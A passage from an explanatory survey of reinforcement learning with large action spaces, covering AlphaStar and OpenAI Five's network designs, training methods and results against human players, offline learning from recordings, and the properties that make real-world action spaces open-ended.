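Selecting three soldiers out of 50 units therefore takes four draws, three to pick the soldiers and one to stop, with at most 51 options each, instead of one draw from about $10^{15}$ subsets. Because the memory includes the earlier draws, the network can learn to stop when the group is large enough or keep adding units of the same type. A simpler design would decide separately whether to include each unit, which would make it hard to send exactly one worker when ten are equally suitable.

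Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the pointer network and other parts of the design contribute. They started with a basic network, added one part at a time, and trained each version to imitate human players. They then measured how often it beat "elite", one of the stronger computer opponents that come with the game:

| Version of the network | Games won |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 0% |
| + action delays | 7% |
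| + pointer network | 36% |
| + transformer | 71% |
| + scatter connections | 87% |

The transformer adjusts each unit's vector using the vectors of all the others, so a soldier's vector can reflect whether it is alone or part of an army. Scatter connections place these vectors at the units' positions on the map, which helps the network relate the list of units to the terrain.

The pointer network and the transformer made the largest differences, of 29 and 35 percentage points. These numbers would probably change if the parts were added in another order, since a transformer that improves the descriptions of units is most useful to a network that can point at them. The agents also hadn't done any reinforcement learning yet. Yekun (2019), in notes on AlphaStar, gives two reasons for testing them at this stage: imitation is simpler to evaluate than a whole population of competing agents, and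 a network that is good at imitation will probably be good at reinforcement learning too. The second reason is a reasonable assumption, but this test doesn't check it.

Even so, the table is good evidence that how actions are represented matters a great deal. All five versions had to imitate players of the same game, and the first never won.

### Why older games are hard to learn from

The policy gradient rule assumes that the current policy played the training games. In practice the data are always a little out of date. AlphaStar's policy had already changed by the time the agent learned from an action, because the games ran on separate machines that fetched new weights every ten seconds, and training used each piece of data twice.

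The usual remedy is to compare how likely the action is now with how likely it was when the agent took it, and to give less weight to actions that the current policy would rarely choose:

$$\rho_t = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\right)$$

Limiting the weights to 1 keeps a few actions that have become much more likely from dominating the update. V-trace, which AlphaStar uses to train its policy, multiplies these weights over consecutive steps to set how much a later result counts.

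The product shrinks very quickly when actions have many parts. An order might consist of ten choices: a type, a delay, seven units and a target. If each choice is 10 per cent less likely under the new policy, the weight of the whole order is $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. After ten such orders it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, so the agent learns practically nothing about how its first order affected what happened after the tenth. Yet the new policy might play almost the same game. It may merely prefer the next point on the grid, or pick the same soldiers in a different order. Vinyals and colleagues say that existing corrections can be inefficient in StarCraft because different actions often lead to similar or identical behaviour.

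They made three changes to deal with it. In V-trace, they treated the action type, the delay and the remaining parts as if they were independent and updated them separately. In the example above, the weight for the action type alone would still be 0.35 after ten orders.

For the critic, which predicts the final result, they left out the correction altogether and used an older method called TD(λ). It trains the critic towards a mixture of what actually happened later and what the critic itself predicted one step later:

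$$G_t = r_t + (1-\lambda)\,V(h_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight actual events get. Without a correction, the critic partly learns how well the old policy would have done. Vinyals and colleagues accepted this error because omitting the correction made the predictions less noisy.

The third change was a new method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which they added to V-trace. It follows the actual course of the game for as long as the agent's next action is at least as good as expected. At the first worse action, it replaces the rest of the game with the critic's prediction:

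$$G_t^{U} = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1}^{U} & \text{if } Q(h_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \ge V(h_{t+1}) \\ r_t + V(h_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q$ is the estimated value of taking a particular action. Learning a separate estimate for each of $10^{26}$ actions would be very difficult, so AlphaStar estimates $Q$ by adding the reward for the action to the critic's prediction for the situation it leads to.

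Suppose the critic predicts a result of 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The agent attacks, and the prediction rises to 0.6. The agent then leaves its army in the wrong place and loses. Measured by the final result, the attack has an advantage of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so training would discourage it. UPGO ignores everything from the blunder onward and uses the prediction of 0.6 in place of the final result, so the attack's advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The method is optimistic by design, and it can also credit an action for good luck that came afterwards.

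Vinyals and colleagues compared learning methods by training agents against a fixed set of ten opponents, on one map and with Protoss on both sides. With V-trace alone, the agent won 49 per cent of its games. Using TD(λ) for the critic raised this to 73 per cent, and adding UPGO raised it to 82 per cent. During training, AlphaStar's critic can also use the opponent's observations, which the policy never receives. These mattered even more, since without them the agent won only 22 per cent.

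OpenAI dealt with old data mostly by avoiding it. At first, its machines played whole games of Dota 2 before sending any data. By then the weights had changed thousands of times, and updates from that data were often useless or destructive. The final system sent data after every 30 seconds of play. In smaller training runs, Berner and colleagues found that data only eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever playing competently.

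These experiments show that both agents depended on fresh data or careful corrections. But none of them varied the number of actions while keeping the rest of the game the same, so they don't show how much of this dependence is due to the action space. Long games and changing opponents may explain part of it.

### Actions that the agent stops trying

Dividing actions into parts makes the network smaller, but the agent still has to learn which combinations work well. An untrained agent that has decided to cast the spell Shrapnel and chooses everything else at random has a 1 in 61,236 chance of picking any particular combination. It will usually cast the spell badly at first, so training will make it cast Shrapnel less often.

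OpenAI's agent could learn never to use a newly added action, because once the action becomes unlikely, the agent rarely tries it where it would help. Suppose the action's probability falls to one in a million per step. At 20,000 steps per game, a hero will try it about once in 50 games. If it helps in only one out of a hundred situations, the hero will try it in a helpful situation about once in 5,000 games, and even then may well pick the wrong target. Berner and colleagues add that the agent may also fail to learn, or may unlearn, other parts of the game that depend on using the action well.

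A mask can't prevent this, since the action is legal. Both teams used an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, which discourages the agent from ruling out any action completely. OpenAI reduced the bonus to a tenth of its initial size during training, so that the agent experimented less as it got better. AlphaStar's training also penalized it for moving too far from the behavior it had learned from human games.

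### What the designers have to list in advance

All of these methods start from a list of the possible action types and the arguments each type takes. When the list changes, the network has to change too. In December 2018, OpenAI let its agent decide on buybacks and use certain items on teammates, and added some related observations. These changes required about 270,000 new weights in a network that had been training for more than five months.

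The agent must also choose its targets from a list or a grid. A pointer network can handle new combinations of units, but each unit must be listed with the usual properties. A grid restricts the agent further. OpenAI Five can't aim Shrapnel more than four grid steps from a unit in any direction, and AlphaStar places targets within the camera view less precisely than a person with a mouse.

Finally, something has to check whether an action is valid. Dota 2 tracks whether a spell has recharged, so OpenAI's filters can look this up before the agent chooses. If an invalid target gets through, the hero loses about an eighth of a second. The filters remove only actions the game would refuse anyway, so the agent has to learn from its defeats which of the remaining actions are bad.

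## How the game agents got enough practice, and how well they played

OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it beat the world champions. It averaged 250 years of play a day (OpenAI, 2019) over 180 days of training. Restarts and failed changes took up the rest of the ten-month training period. AlphaStar trained for only 44 days, but it played 192,000 games of StarCraft II at once. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to get outside a game or a simulation.

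Even with unlimited games, an agent needs opponents it can learn from. A beginner agent that only plays champions loses every game, and the policy gradient rule can't improve it much when every game has the same result. OpenAI and DeepMind dealt with this problem in different ways.

### OpenAI Five plays against itself

OpenAI used self-play, in which the same network controls both teams, so the opponent is always as good as the agent. At the start the heroes "walked aimlessly around the map", according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Their opponents did the same, so a team that happened to do something useful came out ahead.

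Training ran as a loop over several groups of machines:

1. Between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores ran the games. In 80 per cent of the games both teams used the newest version of the network, and in the other 20 per cent the newest version played against an older one.
2. Some of the GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, ran the network and sent its actions back to the games.
3. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, each game sent its observations, actions and rewards to a separate group of training GPUs.
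4. The training GPUs drew random samples from this data and adjusted the weights with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far an update can change the agent's behaviour.
5. After 32 updates, or about a minute, the training GPUs published a new version of the network, and games already in progress continued with it.

The games against older versions guard against what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. An agent that plays only against its latest self needs only the few strategies that beat this one opponent, and it may forget how to handle others. OpenAI therefore saved every tenth version as a possible opponent and gave each a score $q_i$. The probability of meeting version $i$ was

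$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A newly saved version started with the highest score in the pool. Each time the current agent beat version $i$, that version's score went down:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of saved versions. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for rarely chosen opponents having fewer chances to lose points. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Versions that the agent could always beat gradually disappeared from training, leaving those that could still win.

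Self-play doesn't help with gaps in skill that both copies of the agent share. Early agents had no chance against the monster Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough to kill it, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI set Roshan's health to a random value between zero and full in training games, so that the agents sometimes found it nearly dead and could discover that killing it was worthwhile. This was possible only because OpenAI could change the game.

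### Points for more than winning

OpenAI Five's reward added or subtracted points for many things that players generally consider good or bad. Winning earned each hero 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned each hero 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for every unit of gold it collected.

Berner and colleagues then subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so a team gained nothing from a peaceful game in which both sides got rich. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. Heroes grow more powerful and collect far more points late in the game, so training would otherwise have neglected the opening. After 30 minutes, the barracks were worth 1.3 points, while a win was still worth 5.

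The third adjustment, "team spirit", determined how much the five heroes shared. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn none. With a team spirit $\tau$ of 0.3, the hero receives 7.6 points and each teammate receives 0.6. With a team spirit of 1, each of the five receives 2. OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the team, but a low value worked better early in training because it gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions. OpenAI therefore started the value at 0.3 and raised it to 1.

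OpenAI also discounted later rewards, but much less steeply than the factor of 0.99 per step in Murphy's example. By the end of training, a win 20,000 steps away kept about 4 per cent of its value. When Berner and colleagues continued training a trained agent with different discounts, it became stronger the less they discounted later rewards, down to the smallest discount they tried.

To test whether the agent needed all these points, they trained another one that received a reward only for winning or losing. They measured its strength in TrueSkill, a rating that is set to 0 for a random agent. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. The new agent reached 155, well above the score of about 105 for a hand-written bot that could beat beginners. It needed far more games than an agent with the full list of rewards and played the opening less well, but it learned to coordinate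 fights later in the game.

Berner and colleagues were surprised that an agent trained only on wins and losses did so well. But the experiment was small, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, so nobody knows whether wins and losses alone would have been enough to reach that level. With the detailed rewards, the agent at least needed much less practice.

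### Thirty-six hours of play for one update

After the matches against the champions, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from the beginning. Each update of Rerun's weights used a batch of 983,040 steps, and a step lasts 0.133 seconds of game time:

$$983{,}040 \times 0.133\ \text{s} \approx 131{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 36\ \text{hours}$$

Someone playing Dota 2 for eight hours a day would need four and a half days to produce the data for one of Rerun's updates. Rerun made an update about every two seconds and about 1.8 million in total, which required more than 7,000 years of continuous play. OpenAI Five used batches up to three times this size.

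Large batches make each update less noisy. In smaller training runs, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times as large let the agent reach a moderate level of skill with about 2.5 times fewer updates. That is a small speedup for eight times the computing, but they estimated that Rerun would have taken at least five months instead of two with the smaller batch.

Experiments with stale and reused data showed that the data also had to be fresh. In the reuse tests, the best result came from a run that produced nearly twice as many steps as it used. Its training machines picked samples at random, so even when the games produced just enough data, some samples came up twice and others never. Producing more data made repeats rarer and improved learning slightly, but almost half of the data was thrown away, which makes sense only if new games take little compute to produce.

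When the researchers made the system wait so that every sample came from the current version of the agent and was used only once, the agent took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150. It learned about as much from each update, but the machines spent more time idle.

OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing by the day of the championship match. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day, so the total is about $7 \times 10^{22}$ calculations. This figure covers only the training GPUs, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Running the network during games and running the games themselves each cost about as much.

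### Changing the network without starting again

Valve released three major new versions of Dota 2 during those ten months, and OpenAI kept changing what its agent could observe and do. The usual response to such changes is to train a new network from scratch. Doing this every two weeks was impractical, so OpenAI developed a set of methods that it called surgery.

Adding an observation is the simplest case. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies the list of observations $x$ by a table of weights $W$, and OpenAI wants to add some new observations $x'$. Surgery adds new columns to the table and fills them with zeros:

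$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The result is the same as before, so the agent plays exactly as it did. If the new observations are useful, training moves their weights away from zero.

When OpenAI enlarged an ordinary layer, it gave the new units random incoming weights so that they would learn different things, and set their outgoing weights to zero so that they didn't affect the rest of the network at first. This didn't work for the recurrent memory, which OpenAI doubled in size in August 2018, because the memory's output is also part of its next input. Zero weights would have kept all the new units identical, so OpenAI used random weights small enough not to noticeably weaken the agent's play.

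After surgery, OpenAI ran games for several hours before updating the weights again. It also had to perform surgery on all the saved opponents, since they ran on the same new code. This was often enough to handle a new version of Dota 2, because the old policy played well enough under the new rules to adapt. OpenAI switched to the championship match's version only eight days before the match.

Surgery could add parts to a network but not easily remove them, so some obsolete inputs stayed in place with constant values. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member set 128 leftover weights to zero and found that the agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the unmodified version. Changing the same weights in other random directions always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues don't know why setting them to zero helped.

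OpenAI trained Rerun partly to test whether all this had been worthwhile. From the first day of training, Rerun used the final versions of the game, the network and the training code. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five. Rerun then won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. If OpenAI had spent two months retraining after each of its twenty or so major changes, the project would have taken about 40 months.

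Surgery therefore saved time while OpenAI was still working out what to build, but OpenAI Five, which had gone through it, ended up weaker than Rerun, which hadn't. Surgery may not be the main reason, because OpenAI Five had also trained for months with settings that its developers later improved. Rerun had trouble with Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that the enemy can then pick up. The item made Rerun play worse, and the agent recovered only when OpenAI removed it from the game. OpenAI Five, which first encountered the item later in its training, didn't have this problem.

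### AlphaStar begins with human games

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. At each moment of a recording, the network received what the player could observe and predicted the player's next action. Training made the action the player actually took more probable.

The researchers also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called $z$, from every recording. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in order, and everything the player had at any point in the game. The network usually received $z$ along with the observations, so the researchers could later request a particular strategy by supplying its summary.

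After further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, the agent had learned to build every unit in the game. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players on Blizzard's server.

Reinforcement learning then took over, but human games continued to influence it. Besides the penalty for moving too far from human play, AlphaStar in some games received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested the contribution of each in a smaller experiment, with one map and only Protoss players. They report the results as Elo ratings, the type of rating that chess players use:

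| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| + penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| + rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was rated below the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which Blizzard made for beginners and which has a rating of 418 on this scale. Longer training might have changed that. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when the agent just started from human play, but 464 when training also kept it close to human play. Without that constraint, the agent apparently dropped strategies before learning to use them well.

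Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar learned from wins and losses alone. OpenAI Five used almost no human games, but OpenAI's staff wrote their knowledge of Dota 2 into the reward by giving points for intermediate achievements. AlphaStar used almost no such points because DeepMind had it learn about StarCraft II from recordings of human games.

### A league instead of a single opponent

Strategies in StarCraft II often work like rock, paper, scissors. An early attack may defeat a player who has spent everything on the economy, a solid defence defeats the early attack, and a strong economy eventually defeats a player who spent too much on defence. An agent that learns only to beat the latest version of itself can cycle through these strategies without getting better.

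Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents together in what they called the league. Three were main agents, one for each race, which DeepMind later tested against people. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and didn't need to be able to beat any other agents. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the whole league.

The league regularly saved copies of all twelve agents, and by the end it contained almost 900 players. Exploiters often restarted from the imitating agent after the league saved a copy of them, so that they would try something new, but the main agents never restarted.

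About half of a main agent's games were against saved players that it found difficult. If it beats player $B$ with probability $x_B$, the chance of choosing $B$ is

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. With $p = 2$ and three candidates that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it would play about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of these games against them. It never plays against someone it always beats. Another 35 per cent of its games were ordinary self-play against the current main agents, and it spent most of the rest on old opponents that it had forgotten how to beat.

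The smaller experiments support this design. An agent trained by pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also practised against difficult older versions. But the pure self-play agent won, on average, only 46 per cent of games against whichever past version beat it most often, compared with 71 per cent for the other agent. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

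Each of the twelve agents had 16,000 games running at any time and trained on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. It processed about 50,000 steps a second, using each step twice, so about 25,000 of those were new. Steps were 0.37 seconds apart on average, so each agent got roughly 1,100 years of play in 44 days.

### How they did against people

In August 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of very strong players in two games, then lost a third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month, it lost two games to top players at The International, Dota 2's world championship. It had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).

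Berner and colleagues list twelve later games against professional teams. OpenAI Five won all of them, including two against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training.

A team that meets an agent for only two games has little time to find its weaknesses. OpenAI therefore let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, with the same limited selection of heroes. The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Without these games, OpenAI Five had 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99 per cent.

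Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came only after 459 games, and that one team won ten games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* adds that these ten wins came in a row, through consistent split-pushing. In this strategy, players attack different parts of the map at the same time and avoid big battles, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily.

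Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-written bots. That seems right, since most teams never won. But a quarter of the agent's losses were to one team using one plan, so it did have a weakness that skilled players could use repeatedly.

AlphaStar played under anonymous names on Blizzard's public server, which matched it with players who had agreed to take part. The final version played 30 games as each race and reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above those of 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

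Nearly 200 players could still have had higher ratings. *Play Like Champions*, a 2026 paper on using recorded games to coach people, describes real-time strategy games as a challenge that reinforcement learning has "only partially addressed", which is consistent with AlphaStar's ratings. The paper also points out that chess players have learned a lot from strong programs, while StarCraft players have no comparable way to learn from agents.

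AlphaStar played its matches on four maps. Blizzard had changed its selection of seven maps shortly before the test, and DeepMind used the four that AlphaStar had trained on instead of retraining it. Vinyals and colleagues also say their test doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who play it repeatedly. They stopped an earlier round of games when players worked out that they were facing AlphaStar. Training against a league full of exploiter agents should make an agent harder to exploit, but DeepMind never ran a public trial like the one that exposed OpenAI Five's trouble with split-pushing.

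### Similar results with fewer machines

Other researchers soon built strong agents using much less computing power. StarCraft Commander, the agent in *SCC* (2020), used about a tenth of the computing power AlphaStar did, and beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of training with few machines. The team had 144 GPUs and could run 6,720 games at a time, compared with AlphaStar's 192,000. They first copied AlphaStar's league, but for only one race. The agents improved, but in every attempt the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

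The agents may not have explored enough. AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from the agent trained by imitation and catch up with the main agents in about two days. With fewer machines, the same amount of practice would have taken more than ten days, and if the researchers shortened it, the exploiters were too weak to teach the main agent anything.

Han and colleagues made up for the missing practice with human knowledge. They started some exploiters from agents trained to imitate one strategy and let others continue from an earlier exploiter. They also wrote a few rules into the training, such as building anti-aircraft defences after seeing enemy aircraft. A human player learns this from the manual and a few games, but an agent may make the decision only once in thousands of steps and needs an enormous number of games to learn it.

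After 57 days and 25.7 million games, the agent won all 24 games against two Master players, who are one league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Its task was easier than AlphaStar's because it played one race on one map, without having to move a camera. One of the Grandmasters said it was bad at doing several things at once.

Results worsen quickly with still less computing. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports that agents trained for several days, each on a single map, could compete with some of the game's built-in computer opponents.

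### Learning only from recordings

All these agents played millions of new games. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings. It can't try anything out during training, which makes the method attractive where mistakes have serious consequences. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested how well an agent could learn StarCraft II this way, using 1.4 million human games, or over 30 years of play.

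The main difficulty is that the recordings contain only a tiny share of the possible actions. If the agent overestimates an action that nobody took, it plays no games during training that could reveal the error. Many standard methods failed for reasons like this. Offline Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best, was unstable and won no games against the "very hard" computer opponent.

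The methods that worked were more cautious. Mathieu and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the players and a critic to predict who would win if the players kept playing the same way. They then kept the critic fixed and used it to make better-than-expected choices more likely, but only choices of action type and timing. The agent still chose units and targets by imitating people. When the researchers let the critic change along with the policy, the agent improved and then got worse, and they could not tell when to stop training without having it play games.

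Mathieu and colleagues also found that an imitating agent could play better if its training included recordings of weaker players. An agent that learned only from very strong players won 65 per cent of its games against the "very hard" opponent, while one that learned from all the recordings won 84 per cent. An agent trained on all the recordings and then briefly on the best players' wins won 89 per cent.

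The three best offline agents won at least 90 per cent of their games against a version of AlphaStar that had only imitated people. But their Elo was at most 1,578, far below the finished AlphaStar's 2,968, even though they started from much the same human games. The lack of new games doesn't explain the whole gap, because AlphaStar also had a separate network for each race and used several orders of magnitude more computation.

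Recordings of other players can also help an agent that plays its own matches. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) compares the two sources for GLM-5.3, a language model that learned three simpler games either from its own matches or from matches between other players. It came first in Pacman with either source. In AntWar it reached fifth place with its own matches but only nineteenth with other players' matches. In Miracle, other players' matches helped it improve further after its own had stopped being useful. Unlike the offline StarCraft agents, GLM-5.3 could test its policy against all the opponents up to 16 times as it learned.

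## What makes a real-world action space open-ended

OpenAI and DeepMind both expected their methods to be useful beyond games. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that the methods behind OpenAI Five can solve any continuous, two-team, zero-sum environment that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Vinyals and colleagues named personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as problems similar to StarCraft. In all of them, an agent has to decide in real time, choose actions with many parts, and cope with missing information.

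OpenAI attaches strict conditions to its bold claim, while DeepMind attaches none and leaves the simulator and the score out of its list of similarities. By 2025 David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead developers, had become more cautious about what such agents had achieved. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says that these agents "did not leap the gap" between closed problems with one precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards.

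### What OpenAI's conditions exclude

Few conflicts outside games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss. If a company's security team disconnects every server to stop an intruder, it also stops the company's business, so both sides lose. A robot that loads a dishwasher has no opponent, so self-play can't give it an equally strong one to train against.

The restriction to two sides matters because, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, one idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In this form, the agent learns to beat an even mixture of all its earlier policies. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and in these games an equilibrium strategy also limits how much a player can lose to any opponent. This protection disappears with three players, since two of them can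 cooperate against the third. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) add in *AI and Wargaming* that a third player may be able to decide which of the other two wins, so negotiation can become vital. An agent that has learned to defend a network hasn't necessarily learned to attack one, and Goodman and colleagues warn that self-play works poorly when the two sides have very different abilities and goals.

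The condition about parallel copies rules out the most tasks. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes the cooling plant of a data centre as too complex to model properly. But Silver and Sutton count data-centre cooling among the tasks that RL has mastered with a simulator, so specialists disagree about which systems they can model well enough. A robot arm that assembles arbitrary objects poses a different problem, because someone would have to model every new object.

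### A command of 14 characters

None of these conditions limits the number of actions. A command line, where a user controls a computer by typing instructions, shows why such a limit wouldn't help to separate games from the real world. There are 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, including the space, so the number of possible commands with exactly 14 characters is

$$95^{14} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{27}$$

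An agent typing a 14-character command at a terminal can choose from about $5 \times 10^{27}$ strings of printable ASCII characters, about 50 times AlphaStar's $10^{26}$ choices per step. One of these strings is `rm -rf backups`, which deletes the folder "backups" without asking for confirmation. Nearly all the others are gibberish that the computer would reject.

An agent can type a command one character at a time, with 95 outputs, much as AlphaStar builds an order from parts. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this idea to its limit by turning any finite set of actions into a series of yes-or-no decisions. With five actions, for example, the method lists the fifth four times under different labels to make eight options, so the agent can pick one with three yes-or-no decisions. AlphaStar's $10^{26}$ choices would take 87 such decisions,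 and the 14-character command would take 92. For a continuous quantity, such as the force of a push, the agent can choose binary digits until the number is precise enough. However, the agent then has to plan over many more steps, as *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

How the actions relate to each other matters more than their number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because the agent has to try each unrelated action often enough to learn what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2015) describes an earlier method that relies on such relationships. The agent produces a description of the action it would like to take, then looks for the real action with the most similar description. In one test, it chose among about a million 20-step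 routes through a grid with puddles.

Goodman and colleagues call StarCraft "locally continuous", meaning that a small change in a unit's position or health usually changes the outcome only slightly. There are exceptions, such as a soldier who steps out of a wood into the enemy's view. On a command line, small changes often have large effects. `rm -rf tmp/*` empties a folder called "tmp", but with a space before the slash, the same command deletes the folder and tries to delete everything else on the computer. An agent that knows only how commands are spelled can't predict this. Language-model agents have a large advantage because they have been trained on a lot of text about what commands do.

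### Seven properties of an open-ended task

An action space is open-ended if nobody can list its actions and their effects in advance, because new kinds of action and new consequences keep appearing. A computer could in principle print every 14-character command, but the list wouldn't include what each command does. The effect of running a script depends on its contents, and the agent can write new scripts itself. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, defines an action space as any mechanism through which an agent can influence what happens to the system later. On a real computer, that includes many mechanisms that the agent's designers never thought of.

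Several other difficulties usually accompany an open-ended action space, but each of them can also occur alone:

| Property | On a computer network | With a physical machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list the actions | An agent writes a new program and runs it | A robot uses a spoon to lever open a tin |
| No program computes the effects | A new firewall rule breaks a payment service that nobody had documented | A towel folds differently each time the robot lifts it |
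| Actions take unequal time | Reading a file takes milliseconds, copying a disk takes hours | Closing a gripper takes a second, heating a furnace takes hours |
| Some steps are irreversible | A confidential file leaves the company | A drill goes through a water pipe |
| Effects reach beyond the task | A scan for security holes slows down the company's shop | A delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp |
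| The rules change | An update removes an option from a command | A worn pump moves less water than it used to |
| People don't agree on a score | Security staff want to remove old software that the sales staff need | The operator wants speed, the owner wants less wear |

The games had mild forms of some of these properties. AlphaStar had to decide how long to wait between actions, a destroyed building stayed destroyed for the rest of the game, and Valve changed the rules of Dota 2 while OpenAI Five was training. But each game's program always computed what happened next, and no loss carried over to the next game.

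Some real systems have very few actions. A thermostat may only be able to turn the heating on or off. But nobody has an exact simulator of the house, and the people who live there may disagree about the right temperature.

Removing an agent's list of actions makes only one part of its task open-ended. In *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent called YamRL builds its actions from bytes, which a decoder turns into numbers, text, lists and so on. The agent gets no information about which actions exist, what type they have or which task it faces. But as in a game, the environment still determines which inputs are valid, what they lead to and how much reward they earn.

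Researchers disagree about whether the lack of an agreed score is a lasting obstacle. Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of signals an agent could learn from, such as costs, error rates, exam results and energy consumption. An agent helping someone get fitter could earn reward based on their heart rate, sleep and number of steps, and the user's satisfaction could correct this reward over time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are less optimistic, because the owners of a system often don't know exactly what they want. When an agent improves one measure, the owners discover others that it also has to maintain. Even if there are plenty of signals, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and a bad choice may only become apparent after the agent has acted on it.

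### Nine challenges for learning on real systems

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues identified nine challenges to explain why RL had done well in simulations but spread slowly elsewhere. StarCraft and Dota 2 also present four of them: large sets of observations and actions, hidden or changing conditions, delays, and the need to decide in real time.

The other five were no obstacle to the game agents:

- An agent may have to learn from logs of how people or an older program ran the system, because nobody will let an untrained agent control it. The owners usually also demand a minimum level of performance from the start.
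- Practice is scarce. There is often only one plant to practise on, and a single step can take an hour or, in some applications, months.
- The agent has to stay within safety limits even while it is learning. People often take these limits for granted and never write them down, and logs contain few violations to learn from.
- The reward may be unclear or combine several goals, such as speed and low energy use. A good average may also not be enough, since a factory needs every one of its robots to work.
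- The people responsible for the system want to understand the agent's decisions, especially after a failure.

A follow-up paper tested how much such difficulties matter. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, trained agents to control four simulated bodies. One was a cart-pole on which the pole starts out hanging down, and the others were a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The researchers then added several mild problems at once. Observations and actions arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late, sensors were slightly noisy and occasionally failed, the body's physical properties varied a little, and the agent received ten additional observations that meant nothing. Each problem alone had left the agents close to their best performance. Together they had a large effect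 on D4PG, one of the two learning methods in the test:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Usual score | Score with mild problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 860 | 482 |
| Walker | 6 | 983 | 514 |
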